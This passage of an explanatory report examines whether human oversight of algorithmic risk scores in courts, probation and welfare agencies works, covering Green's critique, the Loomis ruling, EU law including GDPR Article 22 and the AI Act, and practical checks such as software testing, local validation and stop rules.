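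The estimate of any one person's catch rate would be rough. If an official catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Planting more errors would narrow that range but could also damage trust in the tool. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, set out a model in which judges respond less to a tool's advice as they see more of its mistakes. They cite evidence that even a few bad warnings about sepsis can lead clinicians to pay less attention to later ones.

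Planted errors would also have to resemble real ones. People who practise on a score that ignores three convictions in the file learn to compare scores with files, but this does not help them notice swapped formulas, because nothing in the file contradicts the result. Closed cases are safer to start with, because in live cases the agency would have to withdraw each planted score before it affected anyone.

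### What courts and agencies have yet to test

The trials in courts and child protection offices compared decisions made with and without a score. They did not test whether some explanations work better than others, whether frequencies work better than risk bands, or whether prompts, planted errors or a statistics course for judges help. The evidence for using these remedies in court still comes from experiments in which people priced flats or read beer reviews.

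Adding a new screen to some of a judge's cases will not be enough to test these measures. According to Raji and Liu, the Wisconsin trial had only one judge, who saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases. They argue that judges prefer to treat cases consistently, so a judge who sees a score in only half of cases may pay it less attention than one who always sees it. Their evidence for this is a simulation, not observations of judges. In a trial of reflection prompts, judges might also carry the habit of pausing into cases without a prompt, so researchers would need to give the prompts to some judges and not to others.

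## What agencies, courts and lawmakers can do

Lawmakers usually respond to doubts about risk scores by requiring a person to make the final decision. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such rules can do harm by making faulty tools look safe. He surveyed 41 policy documents, from data protection laws to the manuals for COMPAS and the AFST. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

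Green's main objection is that people cannot do what these documents require. Agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then expect the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. He cites evidence that officials tend to override scores in the wrong cases and that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong answers.

He also argues that promising human oversight protects the people who chose the tool. Austria's public employment service, for example, praises the objectivity of an algorithm used in deciding what help job seekers receive. When critics point to its limits, the service calls it a "second opinion" that staff must review. Managers can take credit when the algorithm works and blame staff when it fails.

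Later field studies weaken the main objection as it applies to some officials. Allegheny's call screeners limited the damage from wrong scores because they had the caller's allegation and the family's records, and Colorado's teams made better choices with a score than without one. OxRec fits Green's argument much better. Meaningful human intervention was promised in the Dutch register, but probation workers had no way to notice the swapped formulas. Oversight seems to work when officials have independent information about the fault. The claim about blame is harder to test. In Green's examples, agencies cite oversight in their defence, but there is no evidence that they would have rejected the tools without it.

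### Why keep a person in charge

Green wants to keep officials involved in decisions. Judges and caseworkers must treat similar cases alike but also respond to circumstances that the rule-writers did not foresee. Under Louisiana's binding score, the parole board could not respond to such circumstances.

Discretion is also valuable when the score is right. Virginia's judges spared young defendants with high scores without needing to find an error in the formula. It would be sensible to let officials decide how much a forecast should count and make someone else responsible for showing that it is sound. Most legal rules on risk scores give both jobs to the official.

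### Wisconsin's written warnings

The best-known American ruling on risk scores, in the case of Eric Loomis, relies on warnings to judges. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge cited the scores as one of the reasons for refusing probation, and sentenced him to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

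Loomis appealed, arguing partly that he could not challenge a score whose formula the vendor kept secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) and allowed judges to consider COMPAS within limits. They may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

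Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must state these limits, along with five cautions:

- The vendor has refused to disclose how it weighs the facts or calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
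- The developers intended COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The last caution helps a judge understand what the score is for, but the others give little help in assessing a particular score. Without a Wisconsin validation, the score could be too high or too low, and the judge cannot tell which. The warnings are also the same on every report, so they don't help a judge distinguish a wrong score from a right one.

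A better warning would state how many of every 100 Wisconsin defendants with the same score went on to reoffend. The state had no such figure, although its corrections department had chosen COMPAS as the statewide tool in 2012. The court wrote that places using these tools must be able to maintain and monitor them, but it let judges keep using COMPAS without validation in Wisconsin.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a "significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers. They had also refused a brief from the vendor, which Abrahamson thought was a mistake. The court could have allowed for the vendor's financial interest. A page of cautions is unlikely to give a trial judge answers that the state's highest court could not get.

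Green finds the ruling contradictory. The court expected scores to improve sentencing, yet it upheld this sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS, and a score that never changes a decision has no use. The contradiction is less complete than he suggests, because the court also let scores inform conditions of supervision, such as drug testing, which a score could change without affecting whether anyone goes to prison. However, the rule is hard to enforce. A judge influenced by the score can still list a serious crime and a long record as independent reasons, and may sincerely believe that those reasons determined the sentence.

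### The European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A separate directive sets similar limits for law enforcement. Article 22 can cover a fixed formula such as Robodebt's, unlike rules written only for AI.

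An agency can try to avoid the article by having an official approve each result. European and British regulators say that a rubber stamp is not enough, but Green points out that none of the policies he surveyed defines meaningful oversight. Where the law permits automated decisions, people can often ask for a human review afterwards. But the person already harmed by the decision has to request it, and many of Michigan's claimants learned of the accusations against them too late to appeal.

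In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Having a bank employee sign the refusal therefore does not necessarily take the case outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

Under the SCHUFA ruling, a score's influence on a decision is a legal question. Agencies could answer it by recording officials' judgements before they see the score, but not by measuring how often they agree with it. Without such records, an agency can point only to its policy that officials decide for themselves. The ruling concerned private lending under the GDPR, so its effect on criminal justice is less certain.

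Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed a wider revision of digital law in November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states left that change out. The final law could still include it.

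### An explanation the person can use

In a second European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit insufficient. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

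Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that a company could instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. The 22-year-old in the PSA example might be told that without the pending charge he would have had 4 points towards his new-arrest score instead of 7. If the prosecutor has dropped the charge, the defendant then knows what to correct and why it matters.

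This kind of explanation is good for finding false entries, but it would not tell a defendant whether 3 points is the right weight for a pending charge, since he has no records of other defendants. It is also accurate only if the agency knows what its software does. If the Dutch probation services had described OxRec's published formula to a client, the client would have learned a procedure that the software was not using.

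Unlike Loomis, the ruling requires a company that claims a trade secret to show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The regulator or judge will still need an expert to make sense of the formula.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes the overseer's job in more detail. Under Article 14, suppliers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

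Awareness of automation bias gives officials only modest protection against it. Green cites evidence that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an agency could train its staff and give them an override button without finding out whether they notice wrong scores.

The Act's strictest duties apply to uses that it lists as high-risk, in an annex known as Annex III.

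| Use of a risk score | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, or reducing or reclaiming them | High-risk |
| Forecasting offending or reoffending for law enforcement | High-risk, but banned if the forecast of crime rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Helping a court to interpret facts and apply the law | High-risk |
| Choosing which reports of child abuse to investigate | Not named in the list |

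The Act's scope is uncertain in places. A tool that only selects benefit claims for investigation, as Amsterdam's did, is less clearly high-risk than one that decides eligibility. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Act excludes rules written entirely by people, so Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's logic trees would probably have fallen outside it. Agencies can also dispute whether a weighted formula is AI, as the Dutch probation services did with OxRec.

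Few of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties for Annex III systems. According to the National Law Review, it moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses including law enforcement. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same new date for access to essential services. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

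Public bodies that already use a tool have longer to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) lists a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities, which the website SAIG gives as 2 August 2030. According to SAIG, a system in service before the duties begin generally does not have to comply immediately unless someone substantially modifies it. An agency therefore has a reason to install a tool before December 2027 and avoid changing its formula, even if the formula needs re-estimating.

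The same amendment also softened a duty on training. The Act had required suppliers and users of AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but they now have to take measures to support that understanding. The change may matter little in practice, because there is little evidence that general training works.

The amendment also lets organisations that use high-risk systems process data on ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards. The original exception covered only suppliers. European law tightly restricts such data, but agencies usually need it to find out whether a score disadvantages an ethnic group. Dutch probation services could use it to test whether OxRec's neighbourhood score acts as a stand-in for ethnicity.

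### Checks that do not depend on the official

Green would make agencies justify a tool before using it. An agency would publish a report showing that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, that the tool is accurate and fair, and that experiments support any human oversight the agency promises. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. He bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

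The proposal puts the burden on managers instead of caseworkers, who usually cannot refuse to buy a tool as managers can. But a council would not have found OxRec's swapped formulas in a meeting, and a report written before adoption cannot cover faults that appear later, so agencies would also need routine technical checks. The workloads in the table are rough estimates.

| Measure | Who does it | What it needs | What it can catch |
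|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the software with the formula | A tester from outside the project team | Days of work and access to the live system | Swapped formulas, wrong weights, failed database queries |
| Local validation | An analyst | Linked outcome records for hundreds of people at each score, and up to two years' wait | Percentages that are too high or low, poor ranking |
| Trial before rollout | The agency and outside researchers | Random assignment and often thousands of cases | A score that does not improve decisions |
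| Logs of overrides and outcomes | The agency's data staff | A few extra fields and regular analysis | Unequal treatment, doubts that many workers share |
| Public register | The agency | A few days a year | Doubtful inputs and thresholds, once outsiders read it |
| Access for the defence or claimant | A lawyer or adviser, sometimes with an expert | Time in every disputed case | False entries, missing circumstances |
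| Independent inspection | An inspectorate or auditor with legal powers | Specialists and access to code and data | Most technical faults, neglected duties |
| Stop rule | The head of the agency | Staff and a procedure for working without the tool | None, but it limits the harm |

Comparing the software with the formula probably achieves the most for the least work. A tester invents people, including some from every group the formula treats differently, calculates their scores separately and compares them with the scores on the screen. This test could have exposed OxRec's swap before the tool was used on a real client. The agency should run the test through the live system, because Allegheny's fault lay in the database queries, and repeat it after every update.

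Local validation takes longer because analysts have to wait for outcomes. They need about 700 people with a given score to estimate a rate of about 20% to within three percentage points (1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 683). If they needed as many for each of the PSA's six new-arrest scores, the total would be about 4,100. A county that releases 500 defendants a year would need more than eight years to reach that total. Even then, a validation against arrest records would not show whether arrests are a fair measure of crime.

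Trials test whether officials decide better with the score than without it. Detecting a small effect can require a very large trial. If 30% of defendants would normally be rearrested or miss court, a trial needs about 8,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 28%. The Dane County trial had 1,891 cases in total. Green suggests starting with cheaper laboratory tests, first on lay volunteers and then on practitioners. An agency could test practitioners on closed cases with planted errors. Testing can also lead a city to drop a tool, as it did in Amsterdam's pilot.

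A useful log records the official's initial judgment, the score, the final decision, the reasons and the later outcome. An analyst can then see whether officials reject high scores more often for one ethnic group, or whether many officials independently find the scores for prisoners too low. Logs do not solve the selective labels problem, and they can do harm if managers turn the override rate into a target.

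Registers and rights of access let outsiders help assess risk scores. Gijs van Dijck used OxRec's documentation to question its neighbourhood score, but the register's entry also repeated the probation services' own assurances. An entry would be more informative if it gave the date of the last software test and the latest local error rates. Loomis's lawyers could check 21 answers on his COMPAS report, including the number of earlier arrests, but not the formula's weights. Access to the formula would help a defence expert, but most defendants cannot afford one, and testing a weight requires evidence from thousands of other people's files.

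The right to object does little for benefit recipients if the agency has already stopped their payments. A legislature could require the agency to check the evidence before it withholds or reclaims money. This would have helped Robodebt's victims more than an explanation of income averaging.

An inspectorate can demand the code and the records together, which an individual lawyer cannot do. Dutch inspectors found OxRec's errors this way, but only after seven years, so occasional inspection is a poor substitute for testing by the agency. Someone also needs to act promptly on inspectors' findings, as the delay in pausing OxRec showed.

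A stop rule sets out in advance what will pause the tool, who can order the pause and how staff will work meanwhile. A confirmed software error that changes risk categories should trigger a pause at once. Unexpected outcomes should lead to a second check before a shutdown, because they can occur by chance. If 700 people each have a 20% risk of reoffending, the number who reoffend will fall between about 119 and 161 about 95% of the time. An agency that tests six scores this way has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of at least one false alarm, even with a perfectly calibrated tool.

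### When the agency cannot afford the checks

Agencies that adopt scores because they lack staff will reasonably object that they have nobody to do this work. An analyst's salary could pay for another caseworker, and a rule that only rich agencies can meet would leave poor ones with unaided judgement, which also produces mistakes. The injury results of the Colorado trial suggest that refusing a good tool can also do harm.

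Agencies can solve part of the problem by sharing the work of testing a tool. If a test takes 500 hours a year, an office with 1,000 cases spends half an hour per case on it, but 20 such offices sharing the test spend a minute and a half per case. Agencies with too few cases to test a tool alone can also pool their data. Ten counties that each release 500 defendants a year could together gather 4,100 cases in about ten months, instead of the eight years one county would need. They would still have to wait for the outcomes, and they would learn mainly about the average county.

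A state court administration, a national inspectorate or a university could run the shared audit body. It would need the right to see code and outcome records, and funding independent of the vendors it examines. It would also need clear responsibility for the tools. The three Dutch probation organisations that shared OxRec lacked this. Each office would still have to test its own installation, because a shared validation cannot detect a broken connection to a local database.

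Agencies can use their contracts to require vendors to provide access to the code, submit to independent tests before payment and help with a return to manual work. Small agencies have little bargaining power, so a state or national contract would probably get them better terms. Vendors will raise their prices to cover these requirements, but an agency can then compare the full cost of the tool with the cost of hiring more staff.

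An agency that still cannot pay for testing could limit the score to decisions where a mistake does less harm. Green argues that a tool needs stronger evidence when more is at stake. Louisiana's TIGER began as a way to direct counselling and job training to prisoners. Used that way, a wrong score could waste a place on a course or deny someone useful help, but it would not by itself keep anyone in prison.
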